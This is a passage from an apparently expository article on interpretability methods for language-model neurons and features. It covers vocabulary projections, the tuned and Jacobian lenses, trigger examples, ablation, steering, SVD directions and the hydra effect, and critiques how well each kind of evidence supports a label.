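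Another of Oskin's results is harder to reconcile with the BERT alignment. When he used the output embeddings to align two models trained from different seeds, their middle layers represented concepts in coordinate systems about 90° apart, no closer than unrelated ones. Both findings could be true if the vocabulary determines only a small part of what the middle layers do, since averaging over thousands of weights would reveal even a small effect.

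The best-known remedy for drift is the *tuned lens*, which Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023. For each layer, it learns a matrix and a bias vector that transform the residual stream so that the output embeddings can predict the model's final distribution from it. This makes the readings of middle layers much more predictive of the output. But a reading that predicts the output well may still misdescribe the layer, because the learned transformation may pick up an early sign of the answer and produce the answer while the layer is still computing something else.

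In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) compared the tuned lens with another lens on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. On a question whose answer was "red", the other lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red" at successive depths, whereas the tuned lens showed "red" from about 38% of the way through the model onwards. In roughly the first third of the layers, the tuned lens's learned matrix hardly differed from no correction, and its advantage came from the bias. This matters for labelling neurons because the bias is the same for every input vector, so it can improve predictions without helping to tell one value vector from another.

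Gurnee and colleagues compared the tuned lens with their own method on prompts they chose. They also report that the tuned lens predicts the output best at every depth, which is what Belrose and colleagues designed it to do.

### Replacing the later layers with their average effect

The method that Gurnee and colleagues propose, the *Jacobian lens*, asks how a small change to the stream at a given layer would alter the stream at the end. For one input, the answer is a matrix of derivatives called the Jacobian. They average this matrix over token positions and over a thousand texts to get a single matrix J for each layer. The averages include effects on later positions as well as the current one. The corrected score of a value vector v for token w is then

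score(w) = e_w·Jv

The ordinary projection is the special case in which J is the identity matrix, so that the later layers change nothing.

The correction removes the misleading top tokens of the toy neuron whose value pointed at drinks and whose output a second neuron erased. On all four inputs, the second neuron cancels any small change along the first coordinate and does not affect the second coordinate. J therefore has a 1 in the bottom right corner and zeros everywhere else, so it turns the value (1, 0) into (0, 0). The ordinary projection still lists "coffee" and "tea", but the corrected one lists no tokens, which matches the finding that switching the neuron off has no effect.

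With this correction, top tokens describe what adding the vector would tend to make the model output, now or later, after the remaining layers have processed it. This is no longer a direct-output claim. It is close to a causal-role claim, but only for small changes and only on average. If a later layer erased the vector on half of all inputs and left it intact on the others, J would show half the full effect, which would be wrong for every input.

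The researchers validated the Jacobian lens on six sets of prompts in which the model has to work out a concept that appears in neither the question nor the answer. They recorded how high that concept ranked in the readout. The Jacobian lens beat the logit lens on all six sets, though narrowly on two, and the tuned lens came last. Because the researchers fixed the target word in advance, they could not invent a label after seeing the readout.

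A word can appear in a readout even if the model isn't using it, so Gurnee and colleagues also intervened. The model has to identify a spider to complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", and "spider" appeared in the readout. They swapped the stream's components along the directions for "spider" and "ant" and left everything else unchanged. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 such questions, the swap produced the right new answer 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

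Swapping the intermediate concepts (such as "spider") took effect about 17% earlier in the model than swapping the answers (such as "8"), which suggests that the model first identifies the animal and then computes its number of legs. This makes it less likely that the "spider" direction simply contains some of "8".

This is stronger evidence than readable token lists, because changing a wrong direction would not have changed the answer. Some of the Jacobian lens's advantage over other lenses is built in, since its directions are selected for their effect on the output. The recovery test doesn't share this weakness. Both tests apply to the contents of the residual stream, which many components write to, so they don't test the label of any particular neuron. They do make a value vector's top tokens more credible when those tokens are computed with J.

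### Content that has no token

Even this lens assigns only one direction to each token, so it can show "blackmail" only as the fragment "black". Its readings are mostly noise in about the first third of the layers. Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether the method fails there or those layers contain nothing the model could put into words. So little evidence supports using either the ordinary projection or the corrected one on neurons in early layers.

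A model can also use information that doesn't show up in the vocabulary readout at all. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 passages broken into lines of roughly equal width and had it continue them. The model put its line breaks in about the right places, so it must have kept track of the line length. Yet number words were essentially absent from the readout, and replacing the stream's components for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties didn't move the breaks. When the researchers instead asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared in the readout, and the same replacement changed the answer from 46 to 65. The model seems to have the line length in two forms, only one of which is visible through the vocabulary.

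Sparse-autoencoder features show how common such content is among single units. Gurnee and colleagues projected each feature's direction through the lens and used excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) to measure how sharply the scores peaked on a few tokens. One feature scored 20.9, which put it in the top 0.1%. Its top tokens were forms of "limit" in several languages, and it was active on phrases such as "strictly positive" and "restricted by a half-plane". Even at the most favourable depth, only about 15% of features cleared a baseline for kurtosis, leaving aside those that mainly trigger a specific next word.

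Most of the others scored low, and many of these dealt with syntax and bookkeeping. One was active on the variable of a loop that counts downwards, another on the first digit of a page range in a citation, and a third on section headings in academic papers. These roles were easy to recognise from the trigger examples, but the top tokens were unrelated to them.

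## What does agreement between top tokens and activating inputs show?

Finding a unit's trigger examples doesn't require a vocabulary projection, so they are a separate source of evidence about the unit. Researchers have therefore tried to check its top tokens against them. This requires a reliable way to interpret the trigger examples and a rule for deciding when they match the tokens.

### Patterns in the trigger examples

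In 2020 Geva and colleagues drew ten keys at random from each layer of the 16-layer Wikipedia model, 160 in all. They split the training articles into sentences and computed each neuron's activation on every prefix of every sentence. (The prefixes of "I love dogs" are "I", "I love" and "I love dogs".) For each key, a graduate student searched the 25 prefixes with the highest activations for patterns that occurred in at least three of them. The student described each pattern and classified it as shallow, such as a shared last word, or semantic, such as a shared topic.

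The annotators found at least one pattern for every key, and 3.6 on average. The patterns covered 65% to 80% of the prefixes, depending on the layer. Shallow patterns dominated the first nine layers, and semantic patterns became more common in later layers.

The paper prints the complete annotation for one key in the fifth layer. The first pattern covers the 21 of its 25 prefixes that end with the word "press". They include "It requires players to press", "At post-game press" and a sentence about a wrestling move called the Gorilla press, so the key seems to respond to the word whatever it means. The second pattern, "Press/news related", has four prefixes, and three of them also end with "press". The annotator counted "Groening told the press" as an instance of this pattern, but not a prefix in which a company's staff "told gaming press". Three prefixes fit neither pattern. Two of them end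 with "switched", but a pattern needs at least three prefixes to count.

The first label is hard to doubt, but the second may be a by-product of it, since some sentences that end with "press" are bound to be about news. The average of 3.6 patterns per key could include many such by-products.

Geva and colleagues also ran a test that doesn't rely on human readers. They sampled 1,600 keys, took the 50 strongest trigger examples for each, and removed the first token, the last token or a random one. Removing the last token changed the activation more than removing the first, and this effect was weaker in the upper layers. Almost any change to an input with an extreme activation tends to lower the activation, but that applies to all three removals, so comparing them is still informative. The comparison supports the finding that lower layers detect shallower patterns, but it doesn't test individual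 labels. If the activation drops when "press" is removed from the end of a prefix, the activation depended on something about the last token, but this doesn't show that the neuron would fire on new sentences ending with "press", as the label implies.

### How often do random texts share a pattern?

The rule that a pattern must occur in three prefixes is meant to exclude coincidences. Geva and colleagues thought such a coincidence was unlikely in random sentences, but they did not test this with annotators. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues gave annotators random sentences in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021). Two annotators read each set of ten sentences, and a pattern again needed three instances. Both annotators found a pattern in 4 of 29 random sets, and only one did in another 11. At that rate, a single annotator, as in the 2020 study, would find a pattern in about a third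 of random sets. Finding three matches is even easier with 25 texts instead of ten.

So finding a pattern for every key is weak evidence. The coverage of 65% to 80% is better evidence, because patterns covered far fewer of the random sentences. When annotators found a pattern in ten random sentences, it covered about five of them. Across all random sentences, coverage was very roughly a sixth. Longer lists would raise this figure, but probably not to 65%.

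Stricter annotation gives a much lower estimate of how many neurons have a readable pattern. Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, sampled 50 feed-forward neurons from a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B and collected the ten texts that activated each most strongly. One of the researchers read the texts without knowing which kind of unit they came from, and judged 36 of the neurons uninterpretable. The researcher assigned 6 others to surface patterns, such as a particular word, and 8 to broader concepts.

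The models differ, but much of the gap probably comes from the annotators' standards. The same person rejected 35 of 50 sparse-autoencoder features, although researchers train sparse autoencoders to get units that are easier to interpret. In 2020, annotators needed only three of 25 prefixes to share a pattern, whereas Ye and colleagues wanted a clear pattern in the activations as a whole. A reported percentage of interpretable neurons therefore means very little without the rule used to judge them.

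Ye and colleagues also compared trained models with randomly initialised ones. A language model summarised each neuron's trigger examples, then used the summary to predict whether the neuron would fire on other texts. Neurons in Gemma-2-2B scored 0.710 on average, and those in the random version 0.679. In Llama-3.1-8B the scores were 0.751 and 0.656. So a neuron's trigger examples can share a describable pattern even in an untrained network, presumably because a random network still gives different words different vectors, and each neuron therefore responds more strongly to some words than to others.

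### One neuron, three corpora

A pattern can also be real in one collection of texts and absent from another. Bolukbasi and colleagues studied the vector that BERT's final layer computes for a marker at the start of each sentence. They treated each of the vector's 768 coordinates as a neuron and ranked more than 600,000 sentences from four corpora by each neuron's activation.

The Quora questions that most strongly activated neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from a set of Wikipedia passages began with a date and described an event, such as an air battle in September 1940. The top sentences from novels described characters taking things out of pockets and bags. A researcher who had only one of these datasets could have confidently given the neuron a label that didn't fit its top sentences in the other two.

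Annotators found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four corpora. They agreed on a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons and 82% of the sets for random directions. In the 2022 study of top tokens, random vectors were much less readable than real ones. Here, random directions showed patterns about as often as neurons did, so a clear pattern was no evidence that a neuron had a meaning of its own.

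Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the effect partly to the corpora, which occupy different regions of BERT's vector space. A linear classifier could usually tell from a sentence's vector which corpus it came from. The top ten sentences for any direction lie at the edge of one of these regions. BERT places similar sentences close together, so these ten often resemble one another. They checked this by comparing the distances among the top sentences with the distances from each to its nearest neighbours. The two sets of distances overlapped about two and a half times as much when annotators had found a pattern as when they had not.

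A few unusual sentences also contribute to the illusion. One question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was among the top ten for 56 of the 768 neurons, and the most isolated 1% of Quora questions filled 48% of all top-ten places. But the illusion persisted when the researchers removed these questions. Annotators also differed greatly in how many patterns they reported, with one reporting 23 in 40 sets and another 40 in 25 sets.

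Some regularities held in all four corpora. The researchers sorted the sentences into five groups by activation and counted how often each token appeared in each group. For 1.9% of neuron–token pairs, the token's frequency rose or fell steadily from group to group in every corpus. By chance, 1.7% of pairs would show such a trend in one corpus, and far fewer would show it in all four. BERT's coordinates therefore carry some stable information, but reading the top ten sentences is a poor way to find it.

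Random directions may do less well against feed-forward neurons than against the coordinates in the BERT study. Those coordinates belong to the residual stream, where there is little reason for one axis to be more meaningful than any other direction. Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, repeat a common argument that the non-linear function acts on each feed-forward neuron separately, which encourages training to line features up with single neurons.

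The dependence on the corpus is harder to avoid, because trigger examples always come from some corpus. Geva and colleagues had an advantage because they searched all of their model's training text. But they kept only 25 of about 100 million prefixes for each key, so their labels describe what happens at the neuron's highest activations.

### Does the value predict the next token?

Geva and colleagues expected that if a key detects a pattern in the text so far, its value would promote the tokens that tend to follow that pattern. To test this, they took each neuron's strongest trigger example, looked up the token that came next in the article, and compared it with the top token of the neuron's value vector. The *agreement rate* is the share of neurons for which the two tokens are identical.

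The agreement rate was close to zero in layers 1 to 10, then rose to as much as 3.5% in the upper layers, or about 140 of the 4,096 neurons in a layer. A token drawn at random from the vocabulary would match about 0.0004% of the time, so the highest rate is about 9,000 times higher than chance.

But uniform chance is a very weak opponent, because some words are much more common than others. Let p(w) be the share of values whose top token is w, and q(w) the share of strongest triggers that continue with w. If keys and values had nothing to do with each other, the expected agreement rate would be

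Σ_w p(w) q(w)

Suppose that 10% of values had "the" as their top token and 6% of triggers continued with "the". Even if values and triggers were unrelated, that word alone would produce an agreement rate of 0.6%, more than a thousand times the uniform figure. Pairing each value with the trigger of another neuron from the same layer would measure this chance agreement. Geva and colleagues did not report this comparison, so we don't know how much of the 3.5% reflects a link between keys and their own values.

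In another respect, the test is too strict. A value vector ranks the whole vocabulary, but the test compares only its top token with the token that follows the key's strongest trigger. One value in the last layer has "played" as its top token. That word follows 16% of its key's 50 strongest triggers, a high rate for an ordinary verb, but the value would fail the test if any of the other 84% ranked first. The article also shows only one of many possible continuations, so a value that promotes "prison" fails if the author wrote "jail".

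Geva and colleagues applied a looser test to the 100 values that gave their top token the highest probability after a softmax over their token scores. Of these values, 97 came from layers 11 to 16. The test compared each value's top token with the tokens that followed 50 triggers instead of one, and 46 values had at least one match. The best examples are convincing. "Part" followed 92% of the triggers for one neuron, in phrases such as "owing in large part", and "each" followed 68% of the triggers for another.

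How much a single match among 50 triggers shows depends on how common the token is. A token that makes up 1% of all text has about a 39% chance of following at least one of 50 unrelated prefixes, while one that occurs once in 100,000 tokens has about a 0.05% chance. The top token of one value in layer 13 was "extratropical", which followed only two of the 50 triggers (4%). These two matches are better evidence of a link than two matches with "the" would be.

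The near-zero agreement rate in the lower layers isn't evidence against the patterns annotators found there, because the "press" neuron can fire on "press" whether or not its value can be read as a token. If these layers don't use the same coordinates as the output, the top token is the wrong thing to compare.

### Overlap between active vectors and the residual stream

Dar and colleagues proposed a more lenient score in 2022, which compares lists of tokens instead of single ones. Let h be the residual stream at the end of a layer, at one token position. Let x₁ to x_m be the m weight vectors of a given type, such as feed-forward values, that are most active there. The score is

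R_k = |top-k(h) ∩ ∪ᵢ top-k(xᵢ)| / k

In words, R_k is the share of the stream's k top tokens that are also top tokens of at least one of the active vectors. Take k = 5 and suppose that the stream's top tokens are "tea", "coffee", "milk", "sugar" and "cup". We can add the active vectors one at a time:

| Vectors pooled | Top tokens of the vector just added | New matches | R₅ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | tea, coffee, beer, wine, juice | tea, coffee | 0.4 |
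| 2 | cup, bowl, plate, spoon, tea | cup | 0.6 |
| 3 | kg, pounds, sugar, flour, ounces | sugar | 0.8 |
| 4 | Monday, Friday, June, week, year | none | 0.8 |

Adding a vector can raise the score but never lower it, even if the vector is irrelevant, like the fourth one here. For lists drawn at random from a vocabulary of V tokens, the expected score is 1 − (1 − k/V)^m. With GPT-2's 50,257 tokens and k = 100, this gives 0.2% for one vector, 2% for ten, 18% for a hundred and 63% for five hundred. A score of 0.18 would therefore be far above chance for ten vectors but no better than chance for a hundred. Dar and colleagues don't give m in their account of the experiment, which makes the absolute scores hard to interpret.

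They ran GPT-2 medium on 60 film reviews from IMDB and computed R_k with k = 100 for every token and layer, separately for feed-forward keys, feed-forward values and two kinds of attention weights. For comparison, they kept the active vectors but replaced h with a hidden state sampled at random from those they had recorded. The active vectors matched their own hidden state better than the random one.

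This baseline is much better than uniform chance because related tokens cluster, so matches come in groups. If the vocabulary consisted of 500 groups of about 100 related tokens, and every top-100 list were one of these groups, the average overlap would still be about 0.2 tokens, as for uniformly random lists, but one pair of lists in 500 would match completely. If tokens entered the lists independently, even an overlap of 15 tokens, the cut-off Dar and colleagues used to choose key–value pairs for display, would almost never occur.

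The average overlap also rises if certain tokens score well with many vectors. If all top tokens came from the same tenth of the vocabulary, two unrelated lists would share two tokens on average instead of 0.2. A baseline built from real hidden states includes both effects. Dar and colleagues' baseline for a separate comparison of keys with values also includes both. They shuffled the key-value pairs within each layer and found that a key shared more top tokens with its own value than with another.

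The random hidden states are a slightly looser control than this shuffling because they came from the whole collection, not only from the layer in question. If different layers favour different tokens, part of the gap could be due to the layer rather than to the particular vectors that were active.

### Why the score is partly circular

Even with a perfect choice of hidden states, R_k can exceed chance because h already contains the vectors with which R_k compares it. The feed-forward block adds its active values to the stream. Suppose that the stream has length 10 and a neuron adds a vector of length 3 at a right angle to it. The cosine between this vector and the new stream is 3/√109, or about 0.29. If the token scores of both are normally distributed, their top-100 lists will share about two tokens, ten times the number expected by chance, even if the neuron's vector is random. The baseline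 doesn't remove this effect, because a hidden state from elsewhere in the reviews does not contain the same contribution in the same amount.

Keys have a similar problem for a different reason. A neuron is among the most active when its key has a large dot product with the input to the feed-forward block. Choosing the most active keys therefore selects those that point in roughly the same direction as the stream, and the block's output usually changes that direction only partly.

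The vectors for the unit and its activating input are projected through the same embedding matrix, so vectors that point in similar directions get similar token scores, whatever the tokens mean. In Dar and colleagues' test with random vectors, lists of only 1,000 tokens were enough to recover the dot products fairly well. Overlap in top tokens therefore largely measures the angle between the two vectors.

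Applying the same random rotation to all the token embeddings would show how much the vocabulary contributes. The rotation would preserve the angles between embeddings, keeping related tokens together, but destroy their relationship to the model. If the active vectors still beat the baseline by the same margin, the result would be due to those angles alone. For values, one could also subtract the active neurons' contributions from h before finding its top tokens.

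Dar and colleagues also compared each layer's active vectors with the hidden state at the end of the model, and again the correct state scored higher than a random one. This is a harder test for the early layers because many later components have changed the stream by then. But the stream is a running sum, so it still contains whatever the later layers haven't erased. The result suggests that some contributions survive to the output, but it doesn't confirm what any of the vectors mean.

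Geva and colleagues' agreement rate is lower and cruder. But it doesn't have this flaw, because the next token comes from a Wikipedia article and the arithmetic doesn't force a value vector to promote it.

### Neurons that fire on one thing and write another

If a neuron's activating inputs and top tokens match more closely than a good baseline would predict, the match supports both labels, because an error in either would usually spoil it. A mismatch is much harder to interpret. The toy neuron that fires on measures and promotes drinks would fail an agreement test even though both of its labels are true, because the test assumes that a neuron promotes the same kind of thing it detects.

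Voita and colleagues found thousands of *token detectors* in OPT, a family of models with up to 66 billion parameters. A token detector is a neuron that fires at least 95% of the time when the current token is one of a small set, and at least 95% of its activations occur on those tokens. This is a demanding test of a claim about what activates a neuron, because it checks both when the neuron fires and when it does not, over more than five million tokens. The largest model has 5,351 token detectors, most of which detect variants of a single word.

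One token detector fires on "weather", with or without a capital letter. The top tokens of its value include "patterns" and "conditions", and "weather" is among the tokens it suppresses most. Another fires on "title" and promotes "holder". These neurons make sense as promoting words that could follow the detected one. But they would do worse than random vectors on a test of whether the detected token is among the top tokens, since more than 80% of the token detectors write a vector that points away from the tokens that trigger them. If we tested for the next token instead, the "weather" neuron would pass on "weather patterns" and fail on "weather in Paris".

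Comparing top tokens with the current token instead of the next can reverse the pattern of agreement across layers. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) calculated an *input score* for sparse-autoencoder features in two Gemma-2 models. The score is the share of the tokens on which a feature fires most strongly that are also among its 20 top tokens. Scores were high in early layers and near zero in the last third of the layers, whereas the agreement rate of Geva and colleagues, which uses the next token, was near zero in early layers and highest in late ones. A feature in layer 8 that fires on "primary" and has forms of "primary" as its top tokens scored 0.82. A feature in layer 22 whose top tokens are forms of "hair" scored 0 because none of the tokens on which it fires most strongly is among them.

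The high scores in early layers are also less surprising because a sparse autoencoder learns to reconstruct the stream it reads, which in those layers still closely resembles the embedding of the current token. A feature that detects "primary" therefore has to write "primary" back into the reconstruction. Feed-forward neurons aren't trained to reconstruct their input, and the token detectors in the lower half of OPT mostly remove information about the token they detect.

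A list of top tokens misses this opposite behaviour. If a neuron's value is exactly the negative of its key, the top tokens of the key are the bottom tokens of the value, so comparing only the top tokens will show no relationship between them. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, avoid this problem by measuring the cosine between a neuron's input and output weights in 12 models. They call a neuron an enrichment neuron if it adds more of the direction it detects, and a depletion neuron if it reduces that direction. Enrichment neurons dominate the early-middle layers, and later layers tend more towards depletion. Token detectors in OPT remove their triggers in much earlier layers, but they are only one type of neuron in one family of models.

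Some neurons have no text pattern to compare with their top tokens. Voita and colleagues found neurons that fire according to a token's position in the text, regardless of what the text contains. In the second layer of the smallest OPT model, ten of these neurons together cover every possible position. Their trigger examples could be about anything, so an annotator who found a shared topic would be wrong. In some layers of the largest model, more than 70% of neurons never fired on over 20 million tokens of varied text. These neurons have no trigger examples, although their value vectors still have top tokens.

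## What do ablating and amplifying a unit show?

Top tokens and trigger examples describe a unit without changing its activation. To test a claim about its causal role, researchers have to change that activation while the model runs and measure the effect on the output. Such interventions easily produce dramatic results, but many of these are weak evidence about whether the unit's label is right.

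### Five ways to change an activation

Suppose a neuron has an activation of 5 when the model reads a true statement and 3 when it reads a false one, with an average of 4. An experimenter can replace the 5 in several ways.

| Intervention | New activation | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | Always zero |
| Mean ablation | 4 | The neuron's average over a dataset |
| Resampling ablation | 5 or 3 | Its activation on a randomly drawn text |
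| Interchange intervention | 3 | Its activation on a text chosen for contrast |
| Steering | 10, for example | The researcher's choice |

The three ablations are meant to remove whatever information the neuron carries. Zero ablation is the simplest, but this neuron's activation is never near zero, so later layers receive a value they do not normally receive. Mean ablation keeps the neuron at a typical level. Resampling uses only values that the neuron actually takes, but if the random text is another true statement, nothing changes, so researchers average over many draws.

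An interchange intervention also copies an activation from another text, but the researcher chooses the two texts so that a hypothesis predicts the new output. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives an example in which a model is run on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and the activation of one component is stored. That activation is then inserted while the model processes "The Colosseum is in". If the model outputs "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component probably helps to recall where a landmark is. The usual score is the share of text pairs on which the model gives the predicted output.

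Steering sets the unit's activation to a value the researcher picks, or adds a multiple of the unit's output vector to the residual stream.

### What a label has to predict

Suppose someone labels a neuron "units of measurement", ablates it, and finds that the model gets worse at predicting recipes. The neuron evidently matters for recipes, but the result would fit the labels "numbers" or "cooking" just as well, so it doesn't test whether "units of measurement" is the right label.

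An ablation tests a label only if researchers use the label to predict beforehand which outputs will change. If the label is "units of measurement", ablating the unit should make "grams" less likely after "add 200", but should not make "eggs" much less likely after "add two". If both probabilities fall equally, the label is wrong or at least too narrow. The prediction has to come first because people who have seen the results can usually think of a label that fits them, as they can with lists of top tokens.

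Steering studies often change a feature's activation first and label the feature afterwards. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) steered sparse-autoencoder features in the 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3. For each feature, they took its highest activation in their dataset, multiplied it by 2 or −2, and added that amount of the feature's output direction at every token position. A language model compared 72 steered texts with 36 normal ones and described the most coherent change. The researchers kept a feature only if the change appeared in at least 10 of 12 texts in two or more groups of prompts, then inspected the results and wrote its label.

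This procedure filters out features with erratic effects, but the label was based on the same texts it describes. The study ran a further test on four features that made a role-playing model drop its character and talk as an AI assistant. Steering might have merely garbled the instruction to play the character, so Danilov and colleagues steered the features after the character had already replied once. Three of the four still made the model talk as the assistant. This second experiment is better evidence than the first because its result could have counted against the label.

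Huang and colleagues use interchange tests to check GPT-4's explanations, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues use output-based scores. Both methods start from a written description, which the results can contradict.

### Direct and total effects

An intervention can change the output in two ways. The unit's own output vector reaches the final scores through the residual stream, and later components respond to the change. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, separate the two with definitions from causal inference. If Y is the output being measured, such as the logit of one token, then

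total effect = Y(unit changed, later components recomputed) − Y(normal run)

direct effect = Y(unit changed, all other components held at their normal values) − Y(normal run)

An ordinary ablation measures a unit's total effect, while a vocabulary projection estimates its direct effect if the final normalisation uses the same scale as before.

The two can differ completely, as they do for the toy neuron that fires on measures and writes towards drinks. On the input "kg", that neuron and the later one that erases its output both have an activation of 1. The first adds (1, 0) and the second adds (−1, 0).

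| Run on "kg" | Final stream | Logit of "coffee" | Probability of "coffee" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | (0, 1) | 0 | 14% |
| First neuron off, second responds | (0, 1) | 0 | 14% |
| First neuron off, second held at 1 | (−1, 1) | −1 | 6% |

The label "drinks" correctly describes the first neuron's direct effect on the output, because removing the neuron lowers the logit of "coffee" by 1 with everything else held fixed. But the neuron's total effect is zero.

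### Amplifying ten harmless vectors

In 2022, Geva and colleagues ran one of the first experiments in which researchers interpreted neurons from their top tokens before intervening on them. The goal was to make GPT-2 produce less toxic text. Based on an earlier measurement, they chose to amplify neurons with harmless top tokens rather than suppress those with offensive ones.

In that measurement, they compared tokens that a feed-forward layer had raised to first place with tokens it had displaced, using the scores both received from the ten neurons that contributed most to the layer's output. A token's highest score averaged 8.5 for the promoted tokens and 4.0 for the displaced ones. The displaced tokens' mean score was only 0.1, so they lost first place because other tokens overtook them, not because the ten neurons pushed them down overall.

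The researchers listed the top tokens of all the value vectors and searched for words such as "safe" and "peace". In less than five minutes, they chose ten vectors with coherent, harmless lists, without trying to optimise the choice. One list contained "respectful", "honorable" and "decent", and two consisted mostly of forms of "thank" and "thanks". They then fixed the activations of these ten neurons (0.01% of the total) at 3, a fairly high value for this model.

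The test used 1,225 prompts that tend to provoke very toxic continuations. GPT-2 continued each prompt by 20 tokens, and the Perspective API, an automatic toxicity classifier, scored the result. Scores above 0.5 counted as toxic. The researchers also measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting ordinary text.

| Method | Toxic continuations | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified GPT-2 | 58.5% | 21.7 |
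| Ten vectors chosen by hand | 30.8% | 25.3 |
| Ten vectors with a low automatic toxicity grade | 52.7% | 23.8 |
| Self-Debiasing | 37.2% | 23.9 |
| Blocking a list of banned words | 46.9% | not reported |

Amplifying the chosen vectors cut toxicity by 47%, more than Self-Debiasing did. Self-Debiasing is an existing method that instructs the model to continue a prompt offensively, then penalises the words that this instruction makes more likely. Amplification also raised perplexity by 17%, the largest increase in the comparison.

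The automatically graded vectors are the most useful control. Geva and colleagues gave the classifier each vector's 30 top tokens as one text, then drew ten vectors at random from those that scored below 0.1. Amplifying these by the same amount reduced toxicity by only 10%. So activating ten arbitrary neurons isn't enough to produce the large reduction, even if their top tokens are inoffensive. The vectors chosen for their positive themes did much better, as expected from their top tokens.

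However, the two sets differed in more than their themes. All ten hand-picked vectors came from the later part of a 24-layer model, where a neuron's output has fewer layers to pass through, and the procedure didn't match the random vectors by layer. Amplifying the hand-picked set also disrupted the model more, which may have reduced toxicity simply because the output no longer followed the hostile prompt. A better control would amplify vectors with neutral themes, such as drinks, from the same layers, strongly enough to cause the same rise in perplexity.

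The result also doesn't confirm the individual labels. If the label "thanks" is right, amplifying that vector should make the model give thanks more often, but the experiment measured toxicity. It also amplified all ten vectors together, so the one with the top tokens "free", "fit", "legal" and "und" could have contributed nothing. The experiment is good evidence that top tokens can guide useful interventions, but weaker evidence about what any one neuron does.

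### Editing singular directions

Also in 2022, Millidge and Black, then at the AI company Conjecture, argued that neurons were the wrong things to label. Instead, they used the *singular value decomposition*, which splits a weight matrix M into a sum of simple pieces:

M = Σᵢ sᵢ uᵢ vᵢᵀ

The vectors uᵢ are at right angles to one another, as are the vectors vᵢ, and the singular value sᵢ gives the size of piece i. When a component turns an input x into xM, piece i computes x·uᵢ and outputs sᵢ(x·uᵢ)vᵢ. It resembles a neuron with key uᵢ and value vᵢ, but with no non-linear function between them.

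Millidge and Black projected these directions onto the vocabulary of GPT-2 medium. They found clear themes in the feed-forward matrices and in the matrices through which attention heads write to the residual stream. For one set of feed-forward matrices, they classified the 40 largest directions in each of the 24 layers by hand, 960 in total. They required about 70% to 80% of a direction's top tokens to fit a theme, a much stricter rule than the four out of 30 required in the study of value vectors. They found no themes in random matrices.

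They then edited the model. To remove direction i, they subtracted its piece from the matrix:

M′ = M − sᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ

One attention head in layer 22 had a direction whose top tokens were about fire. On a prompt that strongly suggested the word "fire", removing this direction lowered the word's log-probability much more than removing other directions did. Removing a direction about ice raised the word's log-probability.

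This sounds like a successful test of the label "fire", but algebra guarantees most of it. The edit changes the direct score of any token w (its score if no later component responds) by

−sᵢ(x·uᵢ)(vᵢ·e_w)

Whenever x·uᵢ is positive, removing the direction must lower the direct scores of vᵢ's top tokens more than those of all other tokens, because vᵢ·e_w is largest for the top tokens. This would also hold for a random vector. If a random vector's top tokens included "fire", "smoke" and "ash", someone could label it "fire", remove it, and see the direct score of "fire" fall. The same algebra applies to the toxicity experiment. Fixing an activation at 3 raises the direct scores of the neuron's top tokens, and other tokens lose probability because probabilities must add up to one.

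The algebra does not determine whether x·uᵢ is positive on a given prompt. In the ice result, for example, "fire" was among the tokens that the ice direction scored lowest. If the direct effect dominated, removing the direction helped because the head had been pushing towards ice on a prompt about fire. This could not have been predicted from the top tokens alone. The algebra also doesn't determine what later layers do with the change, or whether the model would write differently about fires without using any of the listed words. Predictions about these could fail, so they would test the label.

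The researchers' most informative result was that removing a direction from a single component rarely changed the model's overall behaviour. They attributed this to the model spreading its processing over many components.

Singular directions are also not always unique or stable. If two singular values are equal, we can rotate the two directions within the plane they span and get an equally valid decomposition with different top tokens. If the values are nearly equal, a small change in the weights can have the same effect. In both cases, a label describes the plane more than either direction. Researchers still use the method: *Beyond Components* (2025) uses singular directions to separate computations inside a single head or feed-forward layer, and *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* (2026) proposes them as a training-free alternative to sparse autoencoders.

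### When removing an important unit changes little

The toy neuron had no total effect because a second neuron erased its output. Suppose we replace the second neuron with a backup whose key is (−1, 1) and whose value is (1, 0). On "kg", the stream reaches the backup as (1, 1). Its product with the backup's key is 0, so the backup doesn't fire, and "coffee" gets 25%. If we switch the first neuron off, the stream arrives as (0, 1), the backup fires with activation 1, and the stream becomes (1, 1) again.

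The first neuron's direct effect on the logit of "coffee" is again −1, and its total effect is again zero. But the neuron never influences the prediction in the model with the eraser, whereas in the model with the backup it is the reason that "coffee" has a probability of 25% in a normal run. We can tell the two cases apart by removing both neurons, because the probability then stays at 14% with the eraser but falls from 25% to 14% with the backup. An ablation with no effect is therefore poor evidence that a unit is unimportant, unless we know how the rest of the model responded.

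McGrath and colleagues found both kinds of response in a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepMind's Chinchilla. They used 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport a person plays, and measured each layer's importance to the model's preferred answer in two ways. First, they projected the layer's output onto the vocabulary. Second, they replaced the output with the layer's output on 15 other prompts and recorded how far the answer's logit fell.

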